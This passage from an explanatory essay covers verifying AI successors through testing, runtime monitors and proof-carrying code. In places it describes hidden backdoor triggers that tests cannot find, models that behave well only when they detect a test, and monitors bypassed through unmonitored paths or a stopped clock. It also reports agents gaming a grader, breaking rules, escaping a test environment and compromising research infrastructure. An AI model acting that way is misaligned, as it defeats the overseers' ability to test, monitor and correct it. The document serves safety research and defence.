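*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar forecast with 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing 309 harmful requests 25 times each. Risk estimates for 30 per cent of the queries reliably predicted how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk. This task was easier because the remaining queries were little more than twice as many and paraphrased the same requests.

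Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to measure the small probabilities themselves. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into stages and multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance that can be estimated from a few hundred samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers and repeatedly shift computation to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activity. Both methods depend on some sign that the event is getting closer.

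Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that people trying to misuse the model do not adapt to its answers, so their forecast does not cover someone who keeps adjusting a request until it works.

### Triggers planted so that tests miss them

A successor, or someone who tampers with it, could hide a failure. For example, a coding assistant might write safe programs unless the request contains a particular 128-bit code, in which case it inserts a security hole. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible codes. A tester who had tried a billion random codes per second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding the right one.

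Reading the program need not reveal the code either, because the program can store a cryptographic hash instead of the code itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the code but that nobody knows how to reverse. A careful reader might see that a trigger exists but be unable to produce it. In a neural network, the same check could be spread over many numerical weights, so even the trigger's existence may be hard to see.

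Methods that approach a rare event in stages do not help, because a code with 127 correct bits fails to match the hash just as a completely wrong one does.

A single short input is still enough to refute the claim "The assistant never inserts a security hole." The person who planted the trigger has that input, but the overseer has no practical way to find it. The rule of three still holds for ordinary users, who meet the failure less than once in a million uses, or in a trillion. It does not cover the person who knows the trigger, because that person does not pick requests at random.

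Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for any check that looks only at a fixed, finite set of cases, one can change a program's behaviour in a single case outside the set without changing the check's verdict. The paper also constructs a series of programs that each pass every test so far and fail on everything else. Randomly chosen tests would expose these programs almost immediately, since nearly every input fails, but would miss a single bad case. Both constructions show that a perfect record does not exclude such cases, but not how often real systems contain them.

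### Models that recognise a test

A successor that can tell tests from real work can behave well whenever it believes someone is testing it, without needing a secret code.

Suppose the successor recognises 99 per cent of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30,000 of three million clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the record supports no bound. The overseer usually doesn't know what percentage it recognises, and a more capable successor is likely to be better at noticing that a customer is invented or that a server contains no real data.

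Current models think about how people test them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in a cybersecurity test that frequently reasoned about how to satisfy the program grading them, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". The agents were wrong about how the grader worked, and they broke rules in the hope of a better score rather than behaving well for show. The episode is therefore not evidence that models hide bad behaviour during tests.

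An overseer can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests. This helps with a successor that relies on obvious signs of a test, but not with one that waits, before misbehaving, for something that only real use can contain, such as a future date or news of an event that has not happened yet. Such a successor behaves well in every test that anyone runs beforehand, whether or not it recognises the tests.

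### When the first counterexample is the catastrophe

After most counterexamples, people can withdraw the successor, repair it, and trust the next one more cautiously. But a counterexample to "the successor will never start a nuclear war", or to Fallenstein's "do not destroy the world", may leave nobody to do this. Until a counterexample occurs, the overseer sees a clean record whether the claim is true or false. This is a serious objection to the whole proposal, because it applies to the claims for which trust matters most.

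An overseer can look for a violation where it does no damage, in a simulation or on a small scale. If a successor launches missiles in a war game, the overseer has a good reason not to put it in charge of real ones. If it doesn't, the overseer has learned less. Engineers can load a bridge with twice the expected weight and conclude that it will carry normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually offers no such margin, because it fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. So a successor that manages a small power station safely may still fail with a national grid. It may also recognize that the war game is a test and behave differently than it would with real missiles.

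The test environment also has to stay secure. It did not in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI reports that the models in that incident also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

Another reply is to deploy the successor in stages, with a few users first and more as the record grows. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an overseer who starts with no opinion and sees a million uses without a failure should give only one chance in a thousand that the successor reaches a billion in total without one. Going slowly doesn't change this figure, because it depends only on the number of uses. Staging does limit the damage from a failure if that damage grows with the number of users. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, for example, harms fewer people with a thousand users than with a billion. But staging may not limit the damage from a successor that can design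 a pathogen, because a single user may be enough to cause it.

Staging also gives the overseer data for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which can warn of failures at the next stage. But a system can still fail badly after a long good record. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may set looser requirements for a system early in its life, but they add that this is a political decision about acceptable risk that technical evidence alone cannot settle.

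The most promising reply replaces the catastrophic claim with an *early-warning claim*. If a successor could cause a particular catastrophe only after copying itself to an outside server, the overseer can ask it to satisfy the claim that it never does so. This claim is refutable, it implies that the catastrophe will not happen, and a violation leaves people alive to respond.

Testing the earlier steps can also be far more efficient than testing the whole catastrophe. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study dangerous tasks whose steps an agent must complete in a fixed order. Testers start the agent at each step and see whether it succeeds. In one example with four steps, the agent fails all ten attempts at each step.

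At 97.5 per cent confidence, forty failed attempts at a whole task would show only that attempts succeed less than about 9 per cent of the time. With ten failed attempts at each of four steps, the worst case is about a 9 per cent chance of success at every step. The chance of completing all four in a row is then the unrounded figure to the fourth power, or about one in 17,000.

How much protection the record of passed tests offers depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the claim that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task within 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves its work, or leaves notes for later copies of itself, is therefore much more dangerous than the same agent without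 a memory.

The calculation also assumes that no route to the catastrophe skips a step, and that the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests do not check the second assumption. Their example shows why an average is not enough. Suppose an agent succeeds at every step in one out of 100 campaigns and at none in the others. Each step then succeeds one time in 100 when tested separately, which suggests a chance of one in 10,000 for two steps in a row, but the true chance is one in 100. An agent that misbehaves only after it sees a certain signal fits this pattern.

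An early-warning claim protects people only if somebody notices a violation while the successor is running, recognises what it means, and can stop the successor before it takes the remaining steps. OpenAI writes that one of its teams saw instances of disallowed internet access in late May 2026, weeks before the July incident, but that the wider implications were not yet clear.

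## Monitoring a running successor

A monitor checks a successor's real work, so it is useful whether or not the tests resembled that work. It checks each event in the trace and reports or stops violations. It cannot show that the successor would never attempt something forbidden. But if it stops every attempt, the rule holds for the successor and monitor together, and the overseer does not have to trust the successor's promise to obey it.

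### From events to a verdict

Engineers call this technique *runtime verification*. It works as follows.

1. Someone writes the requirement in a formal language, and a tool or a programmer turns it into a monitor.
2. Probes in the running system send the monitor a stream of events, such as "opened a file" or "sent a message".
3. After each event the monitor gives a verdict. "Violated" means that no continuation of the trace could meet the requirement, and "satisfied" means that every continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".

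The first two verdicts are final. A monitor that could withdraw them would only be guessing.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues) gives the example of a system with only three events: failure, success and recovery. The system must never fail and must eventually succeed. The table shows the verdicts on each part of this requirement, and on the whole, as events arrive.

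| Events so far | Failure never occurs | Success eventually occurs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| recovery | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| recovery, success | undecided | satisfied | undecided |
| recovery, success, failure | violated | satisfied | violated |

A single failure refutes "failure never occurs", but no finite trace can confirm it. One success confirms "success eventually occurs", but no finite trace can refute it, because even after a million recoveries the next event could be a success. If a system recovers forever without failing or succeeding, it violates the requirement that both claims hold, but the monitor never reaches a verdict.

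Monitoring can never confirm or refute some requirements. For example, it cannot settle whether recovery occurs only finitely often, because after any finite trace the recoveries could stop or go on forever.

### Competing definitions of "monitorable"

Researchers disagree about which requirements count as monitorable. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) compares the main definitions. Viswanathan and Kim gave the first, under which a requirement is monitorable if it is a safety property and a program can list all the finite traces after which the requirement can no longer be met. These are exactly the Π₁ requirements, so the definition allows the same requirements as the limit to refutable claims. "Failure never occurs" meets the definition, but the combined requirement does not.

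Pnueli and Zaks require only that, whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to a verdict. The combined requirement meets this definition because a failure is always still possible and would produce a verdict. "Recovery occurs only finitely often" does not meet it. A later definition by Bauer and colleagues is equivalent for infinite traces.

Aceto and colleagues trace the disagreement to what people expect a monitor to guarantee. If it only has to avoid wrong verdicts, every requirement is monitorable, since a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. A stronger guarantee is that the monitor can reach a verdict on at least one trace. A still stronger one is that a verdict must always remain possible, whatever the monitor has observed so far. Pnueli and Zaks's wording could mean either of the last two.

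If the system may stop at any time, monitoring can catch every violation and recognise every success only for a requirement that every trace meets or that none does. A trace with no events already meets the requirement or breaks it, so the monitor would have to give its final verdict before anything happened, and that verdict would apply to every trace.

An overseer who relies on a successor's promise mainly needs the monitor to catch every violation, and only safety properties allow that. Under the looser definition, a promise could count as "monitorable" even if the successor could break it by stalling without setting off an alarm. This is a good argument for relying only on refutable claims when a missed violation would be harmful. An overseer who needs only an occasional useful alarm can monitor many more kinds of promises.

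### Counterexamples that no program can recognise

Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite trace. Roşu shows in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that recognising the violation can still be arbitrarily hard.

The construction uses two events, 0 and 1, and any set S of whole numbers. The rule allows the first 0 only if the number of 1s before it is in S, and allows anything afterwards. This is a safety property because no later event can undo a violation. A monitor has to count the 1s and, when the first 0 arrives, decide whether the count is in S. Conversely, anyone with such a monitor could find out whether 4 is in S by feeding it four 1s and a 0. Monitoring the rule is therefore exactly as hard as deciding which numbers are in S.

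Suppose we number all computer programs, and S contains the numbers of those that stop on every input. The trace 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 then breaks the rule if program 4 runs forever on some input. This counterexample is only five events long, but no procedure can recognise such counterexamples in general. The coding assistant that must never deliver a program that runs forever is a more natural example of the same problem.

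Roşu also points out that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, but only as many programs as whole numbers, so almost all safety properties have no program that can monitor them. Engineers, however, mostly write rules about the order of simple events, such as "log in before opening the file", and tools can turn these into monitors automatically. Rules about what the successor's output means or will do are harder to monitor.

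Even a computable check may be too slow. If S encodes a problem with no known fast general method, the monitor may not finish its check until long after the successor has acted. A monitor that stores the whole trace and rechecks it after every event also gets slower as the trace grows, so it is a poor choice for an agent that runs for weeks. A good monitor keeps only what it needs, such as a 20-bit counter for checking every millionth event.

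### Detecting a violation after the harm

Viswanathan and Kim require only that a program can eventually list every violation. Suppose a coding assistant must never deliver a program that crashes, and that each program runs without input. A monitor can start each delivered program and wait. If one crashes after a year, the monitor has found a real violation, but users have already relied on the program for a year. The claim is refutable and the monitor eventually detects every violation, but it doesn't prevent any.

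Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider give an example from operating systems in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. A service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program reports that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The rule is that no program may use the resource after reporting that it has finished. A simple monitor raises the alarm at the first such use, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the report, whether the program will ever use the resource again, and no procedure can do that for every program.

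Hamlen and colleagues conclude that monitors can enforce only Π₁ rules, but not all of them. Earlier work by Schneider and Viswanathan had seemed to show that monitors could enforce every Π₁ rule. To enforce a rule, a monitor also needs an intervention that works in time and does not itself break the rule. For example, a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce the rule "the program never stops".

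An overseer may do better to monitor an earlier, visible step, as with early-warning claims about catastrophes. For example, the overseer could check the claim "the assistant never delivers a program that has not passed these tests".

### Halting a program and editing its actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, requires two things of a monitor that enforces a rule. Every run that the outside world sees must obey the rule, and the monitor must not change a run that already obeys it.

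Schneider's monitors can either allow each action or halt the program, and Ligatti and colleagues prove that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce, for example, the rule that a program which changes any data must eventually perform an audit. Halting the program when it first tries to change a record may cut short a run that would have included the audit, but if the monitor allows the change, the audit may never happen.

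An *edit automaton* can also suppress an action and insert it later. It withholds the change while the program continues as if the change had happened. When the audit arrives, it carries out everything it has withheld. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

With this technique, edit automata can enforce every rule with the following features:

- A program that does nothing obeys the rule.
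- A computer can determine whether any given finite trace obeys it.
- An infinite run obeys it exactly when the run obeys it at infinitely many points along the way.

This covers some liveness properties and every safety property a halting monitor can enforce, except rules that even an idle program breaks. It does not cover the rule that every opened file is eventually closed. A program could always open the next file before closing the last one. It would eventually close every file, but there would never be a moment when all of them were closed and the monitor could safely release what it was holding.

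By editing the successor's actions, a monitor can ensure that no change takes effect before an audit, a claim that a single early change would refute. The monitor does not make the successor perform the audit, so it does not enforce a promise that the audit will eventually happen, which no finite trace can refute. If the successor never performs the audit, its work has no effect.

A monitor can't hold back every action while it checks what the program does next. It can't withhold an email until it sees how the program reacts to the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Other actions have a different effect if they are delayed, such as an order to buy shares at today's price.

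### Checking, monitoring or rewriting the program

Monitoring is one of three ways to enforce a rule on an untrusted program. *Static analysis* examines the program before it runs and must always reach a yes-or-no answer. *Program rewriting* changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule, but preserves the behavior of a program that already obeyed it. Hamlen and colleagues compare what each method can enforce.

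| Method | Rules it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | exactly the decidable rules, where a procedure can always tell whether a program obeys | The program stops within 100 steps. |
| Monitoring | the Π₁ rules that rewriting can also enforce | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer. |
| Rewriting | nearly all decidable rules, many Π₁ rules and some rules outside Π₁ | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist. |

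The secret file shows why rewriting can do more. A program obeys this rule only if it behaves the same with and without the file, so no single run can refute the claim that it obeys. A rewriter can enforce the rule without comparing runs, by changing the program so that every directory listing leaves the file out. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can.

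This is an exception to the idea that an overseer should rely only on refutable claims. The overseer can be sure that the rule holds even though no finite case would have exposed a successor that broke it, but only by trusting the rewriting rather than the successor's claims.

Rewriting has limits too, but a rule's position in the arithmetical hierarchy does not determine whether a rewriter can enforce it. Under one standard definition of when two programs behave alike, Hamlen and colleagues find a Π₂ rule that a rewriter can enforce and an existence claim, "the program stops on at least one input", that it can't.

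Static analysis finds a problem before the program runs. It can also enforce a stricter rule in place of an undecidable one. For instance, it can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps, though this also rejects good programs that take longer. Static analysis is hard to do on a large neural network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, treats runtime verification as a complement for systems that contain a language model, where checking the whole system beforehand is currently impractical.

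### How often practical requirements cannot be monitored

Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas based on a survey of common patterns in software specifications. The formulas are in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Mascle, Neider and colleagues, reports that for 43 of the formulas, or 44 per cent, the monitor never reaches a verdict on any trace.

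These 97 formulas are patterns, and the figure is not weighted by how often engineers use each one. If most real requirements follow a few simple patterns, the share of real requirements that cannot be monitored could be much lower or much higher. But the figure shows that the problem affects ordinary requirements, not only contrived ones.

Mascle and colleagues made all 97 formulas monitorable by replacing plain true or false with five grades. For example, if a drone must remain stable throughout its flight and bad weather makes the take-off shaky, an ordinary monitor reports a violation and gives no more information for the rest of the flight. The graded monitor reports that the drone has not always been stable, and later that it has been stable at least once. It leaves undecided whether the drone will stay stable from some point on.

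Full coverage therefore guarantees less than it seems to. If the requirement is that the drone becomes stable infinitely often, the graded monitor can only ever establish that it has been stable at least once, which doesn't settle whether the requirement holds.

### Assumptions that make a requirement monitorable

An overseer who knows something about the system can sometimes reach a verdict that the trace alone would not support. Henzinger and Saraç's *Monitorability Under Assumptions* considers the requirement that an acknowledgement follows every request. No finite trace settles whether the system meets this requirement, because the system could go on to send acknowledgements forever or receive requests forever without answering.

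The overseer can assume that if two requests arrive with no acknowledgement between them, the system has broken down and will never acknowledge anything again. Under this assumption, two requests in a row refute the requirement, which no finite trace could refute on its own. A finite trace can also refute the assumption, by showing an acknowledgement after two requests in a row.

The monitor still cannot catch a system that ignores one request if no other request arrives, because the verdict then stays undecided forever. The property is monitorable in the sense of Pnueli and Zaks, but not in the stricter sense that an overseer would usually want.

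Claims with deadlines also depend on the monitor's clock continuing to run. Otherwise, "The system obeys every stop order within ten seconds" can't be refuted. If a successor could stop the clock, it could ignore the order and the monitor would never record a missed deadline.

Adding an assumption can make a monitorable requirement unmonitorable. For example, the requirement that failure never occurs and recovery occurs only finitely often is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because a failure at any time would show that the requirement is violated. If the overseer assumes that failures are impossible, this rules out the only events that could lead to a verdict, so the requirement is no longer monitorable.

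### Enforcing written rules on AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model acts mainly through *tool calls*, such as a request to read a file or issue a refund, which makes these calls a natural place for a monitor to intervene. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor pauses a call before it runs and works out what state the call would lead to. If that state breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent so it can try something else. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

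*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for such rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule requires an agent to ask the user before transferring money to anyone who is not a verified family member. Other responses stop the agent or make it reconsider its plan. In the paper's experiments, the rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household robots, and the checks took milliseconds.

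Many rules depend on what the agent did earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires approval for an object before any irreversible action on it. It also cites a set of attacks that succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. These attacks combine calls that are harmless individually, so a monitor that judges each call in isolation would miss them.

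*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In one test, a customer asks an online shop's agent about a return. The agent may look up the order only after it has identified the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and their results. When the language model proposes a new call, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, the model has to propose another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

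The table shows how two models from 2025 performed on retail and airline customer service tests. The last two columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed tasks, alone | Completed tasks, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

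The monitor did not make the agents less useful, probably because they often make a better call after one is blocked. On average, models with downloadable weights followed the rules 38 per cent of the time without a monitor, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

The 100 per cent follows from the design, since Agent-C blocks every call that breaks a formal rule. It does not show that the rules cover everything the shop cares about. Writing the rules is a weak point. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots, about 96 per cent of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards, so even a monitor that enforced them perfectly would have missed the other 29 per cent.

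Some newer systems try to intervene before or after the call. The monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) samples possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation, and intervenes when the risk is too high. This reduced violations in several test environments without significantly harming the agents' performance. The agents had been told the rules at every step and still broke some of them.

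*Kairos* (2026) implements the edit automaton. When it is unclear whether an action is authorised, the monitor holds it in a staging area and releases or refuses it later. A monitor that must decide at once would have to block legitimate work or let some attacks through. When a monitor refuses a held action, it has to notify the agent, which may otherwise continue as though the action had succeeded.

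*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts requests to the operating system before they take effect. It uses fixed rules for some requests and has a language model judge whether the others are necessary and safe, which covers cases that nobody wrote a rule for. A mechanical check could still refute an overseer's claim that no request runs without approval, but not the claim that no unsafe request runs, because the language model may mistakenly approve an unsafe request and the trace may not show the mistake.

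### What the monitor has to see

All of this assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a monitor's position determines which actions it can observe and which effects it can block. A monitor of tool calls records "run this script" but may not detect what the script then does. If the script opens a file, an operating-system monitor detects that, but may not have information about which task it was for.

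Developers can easily overestimate how much a monitor covers. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a monitor built into an experimental operating system for AI agents, claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system went through the monitor. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of which went through it, and the revised version withdraws the claim. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the agents got out by a path that the tests had treated as harmless.

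One way to close such gaps is to ensure that requests fail if they bypass the monitor. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can add a password or key to a web request after approving it. If the agent never has that password or key, a request that bypasses the monitor arrives without it, and the service can reject the request.

The events must also contain the information that the rule depends on. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that lacks the computing power to recognise a violation from one that never receives the relevant events. Better algorithms may help the first, but only better access can help the second. One of Agent-C's rules allows refunds only to the original means of payment or to a gift card. The record of tool calls may not show how the customer paid, so the monitor looks this up in the order database and can misjudge a refund if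 the database is wrong.

A successor's purpose is harder to determine than its actions. It may copy a file as a backup or as a step towards stealing it, and the tool call can look identical in both cases. With current AI models, the best evidence of purpose is often the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which a monitor can also read. But a model that can plan without writing out its reasoning, or control what it writes, may leave its purpose out.

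The monitor checks a rule such as "no refund before the customer is identified" against tool calls alone, so unreliable written reasoning does not affect it. A rule against copying files in order to steal them depends on the successor's purpose, so an overseer who cannot rely on the written reasoning may have to forbid the copying itself.

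## Successors that come with proofs

A monitor has to see every relevant action and stop the forbidden ones in time. If a successor comes with a formal proof that none of its runs breaks a rule, the overseer can check the proof mechanically before the successor runs instead of taking its word. Such a proof rules out even failures that no test would find. For example, if a coding assistant inserts a security hole only in response to a secret 128-bit code, the claim that it never inserts one is false, so no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove that claim, however well the code is hidden.

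The overseer still has to trust the program that checks the proof, the axioms the proof uses and the formal wording of the rule. These are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to show that the successor follows the rule.

### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to run untrusted programs safely at full speed. Their solution, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, was *proof-carrying code*, a program delivered with a formal proof that it obeys a stated policy.

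1. The recipient publishes the policy. It includes the permitted rules of proof and the conditions that the recipient guarantees when it starts a program.
2. A *condition generator*, which is part of the policy, turns a program into a formula. If the formula is true, every run of the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it along with the program.
4. The recipient runs the generator on the program it received and checks that the proof really proves the resulting formula. If it does, the program can run without further checks.

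Step 4 makes tampering harmless. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer matches it. If the altered program still passes, it obeys the policy too.

In one example, the operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The sample program adds one to the data word and writes it back if the tag allows this. The generator works backwards from the last instruction and collects the conditions that make each instruction safe. The resulting formula amounts to the condition that both words are readable and that the data word is writable if the tag is not 0. This follows almost directly from the operating system's guarantees, and the checker confirmed the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

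Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is simple. Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C code. The scheme therefore suits an overseer less capable than the successor. A digital signature would be quicker to check, but it shows only who supplied the program, not whether the program is safe.

The scheme was tested on four packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking each proof took at most 2.4 milliseconds. Once checked, they ran about ten times faster than filters under a standard method that checks memory accesses as they happen. For one filter, the time saved made up for the proof check after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the test network.

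The policy also guaranteed that every filter stops. Termination is normally a liveness property, but the policy allowed only forward jumps, so a filter with 47 instructions must stop within 47 steps, a claim that a finite run could refute.

### A finite proof about infinitely many runs

Most programs contain loops and can run forever. Suppose a successor may pay refunds from a $100 budget, and every request goes through a small program called the gate. The gate keeps a count that starts at 0. When a request arrives, the gate adds the requested amount to the count. If the result is at most 100, it pays the refund and stores the new count. Otherwise, it refuses the request and leaves the count unchanged. The total paid must never exceed $100.

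There are infinitely many possible sequences of requests, so nobody can test them all. We need what programmers call an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out a violation. The rule itself does not work as an invariant, because a step could break it. If the gate had paid out $90 but its count were still 0, it would pay another $50. The proof has to show that this situation never arises. A stronger statement works: "The total paid equals the count, and the count is at most 100."

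1. At the start, the total paid and the count are both 0, so the statement is true.
2. If the statement is true before a request, it is true afterwards. A payment raises the total and the count by the same amount, and the gate pays only if the new count is at most 100. A refusal changes nothing.
3. If the statement is true, the total paid is at most $100, so there is no violation.

By induction, the rule holds after any number of requests. The proof covers individual steps rather than a whole run. It assumes nothing about where the requests come from, so a neural network that nobody understands could generate them.

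Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* gives a similar example, a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The program's invariant is that one part of the processor's memory always holds a valid list and another a whole number. The generator then produces one condition for entering the loop and another for each pass through it.

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand for a routine of only 39 instructions, and they called this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. A producer who can't find a proof can add checks that make the program slower but easier to prove safe. The refund gate's comparison with 100 is one such check. It acts as a built-in monitor, and the proof shows that no payment bypasses it.

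### Using proofs to approve rewrites

Fallenstein and Soares applied a similar scheme to an agent's next version. In their *suggester–verifier* design, the agent takes a default action unless an untrusted suggester proves that another action, such as a rewrite, is at least as good. They relate this to Ben Goertzel's aim of building an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. A default such as doing nothing keeps the agent safe, and the suggester is meant to make it beneficial.

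The agent only needs a definition of each plan's expected results in the language of set theory, because a proof can compare two plans without calculating those results. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has nearly the same design, except that by default it continues unchanged.

Both designs run into the Löbian obstacle, because the agent has to vouch in advance for proofs that its successor will accept. An operating system that receives packet filters doesn't have to do this, because it checks each proof on arrival and the filters cannot change the checker.

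An overseer can use the same arrangement for a system that rewrites itself by keeping the checker outside the part that the system can change. The policy would have to forbid every version from altering the checker or installing a new version without running the checker on it. The overseer can then rely on an invariant: "The running version came with a valid proof that it obeys the policy." This is true at the start if the first version has such a proof, and every permitted rewrite preserves it. The overseer has to believe that the theory behind the proofs is consistent, but no version has to prove this about its successors. However, the system can never adopt a better checker or stronger axioms unless the overseer intervenes.

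The self-improving systems that Moser and colleagues describe accept changes on weaker evidence than proofs, such as test scores or an automated review. Test scores become less reliable as a system tries more candidates. Suppose a system generates 1,000 new versions, each of which fails once in 100 uses, and accepts any version that passes 500 tests. About seven will pass by luck. If a correct proof checker decides which versions to accept, the number of candidates doesn't matter, because no valid proof exists that an unsafe version is safe.

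A search through many candidates can also find flaws in the gate. Kang and Kim compare the program that grades an AI system's test results to a proof checker, and note that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked the grader first.

### What undecidability rules out

*Rice's theorem* states that if some computable functions have a property and others don't, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property. Like Turing's theorem, it does not rule out a proof of safety for one particular program, such as the refund gate.

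A recipient of proof-carrying code rejects every program that lacks a proof, including some safe ones, so it doesn't have to sort all programs into safe and unsafe. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in ZFC and send out the customer file if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program is safe, but ZFC cannot prove this. An overseer loses little by rejecting such a program. For useful programs, Kang and Kim recommend designing the system from the start so that it has a proof, rather than looking for one after it is built.

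Recent impossibility results don't rule this out. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure for certifying the safety of general AI systems can be infallible, complete and practical in running time all at once. A complete procedure would recognise every safe system, which proof-carrying code doesn't attempt. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a related result by Agarwal that alignment is undecidable for systems able to run any program, but adds that such results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

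### Whether a certificate survives a rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a rule that turns each program into its next version. The theorem assumes that

- how the next version behaves depends only on how the current one behaves,
- the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and
- a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can determine for every program whether the rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status", which some but not all programs have.

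The paper draws two conclusions that don't follow from the theorem. The first is that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. The second is that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. The paper's own example is a counterexample to the first. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite removes its answers for every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we also know that the next one won't be. The only undecidable question in this example is whether the current version is safe.

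For prohibitions, such as never sending out the customer file, the first conclusion holds if we change the assumptions slightly. A program that does nothing satisfies any prohibition. Suppose the rewrite keeps this program safe but makes some other safe program Q unsafe. For any program M, we can build a program that silently simulates M and behaves like Q if M stops. This program is safe whether or not M stops, but its next version is safe only if M runs forever. If we could always predict whether the next version is safe, we could therefore determine whether M stops, which no procedure can do for every M.

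The second conclusion fails even for prohibitions, because the argument still depends on a rule that turns some safe programs into unsafe ones. A rule that installs a new version only with a valid proof, and otherwise keeps the old one, never makes a safe program unsafe if the trusted base is correct. A system under such a rule could keep changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply to rules that permit only a suitable set of changes. The paper also notes that, with proof-carrying code, the system has to wait for each check and give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex.

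The paper's argument against using one AI system to supervise another has a similar gap, because it doesn't account for proof checkers. The argument is that a weaker supervisor can inspect only a limited part of the system's behaviour, and that one strong enough to do better needs its own supervisor. A proof checker reads the program and a proof that covers every input, so it doesn't need to observe behaviour and can be much simpler than the system it checks.

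### Four ways a proved system can still fail

Kang and Kim identify four things that must be right before a proof makes a deployed system safe. The table applies them to the refund gate.

| What must be right | How the company could still overspend |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs. | A bug lets it accept a bad proof for a gate that never updates its count. |
| The theory is consistent. | The axioms contradict each other, so every claim has a proof. |
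| The formal definition of safety matches what people meant. | The rule counts bank transfers but not gift cards. |
| The model matches the deployed system. | The company runs two copies of the gate, each with its own count, and pays out $200. |

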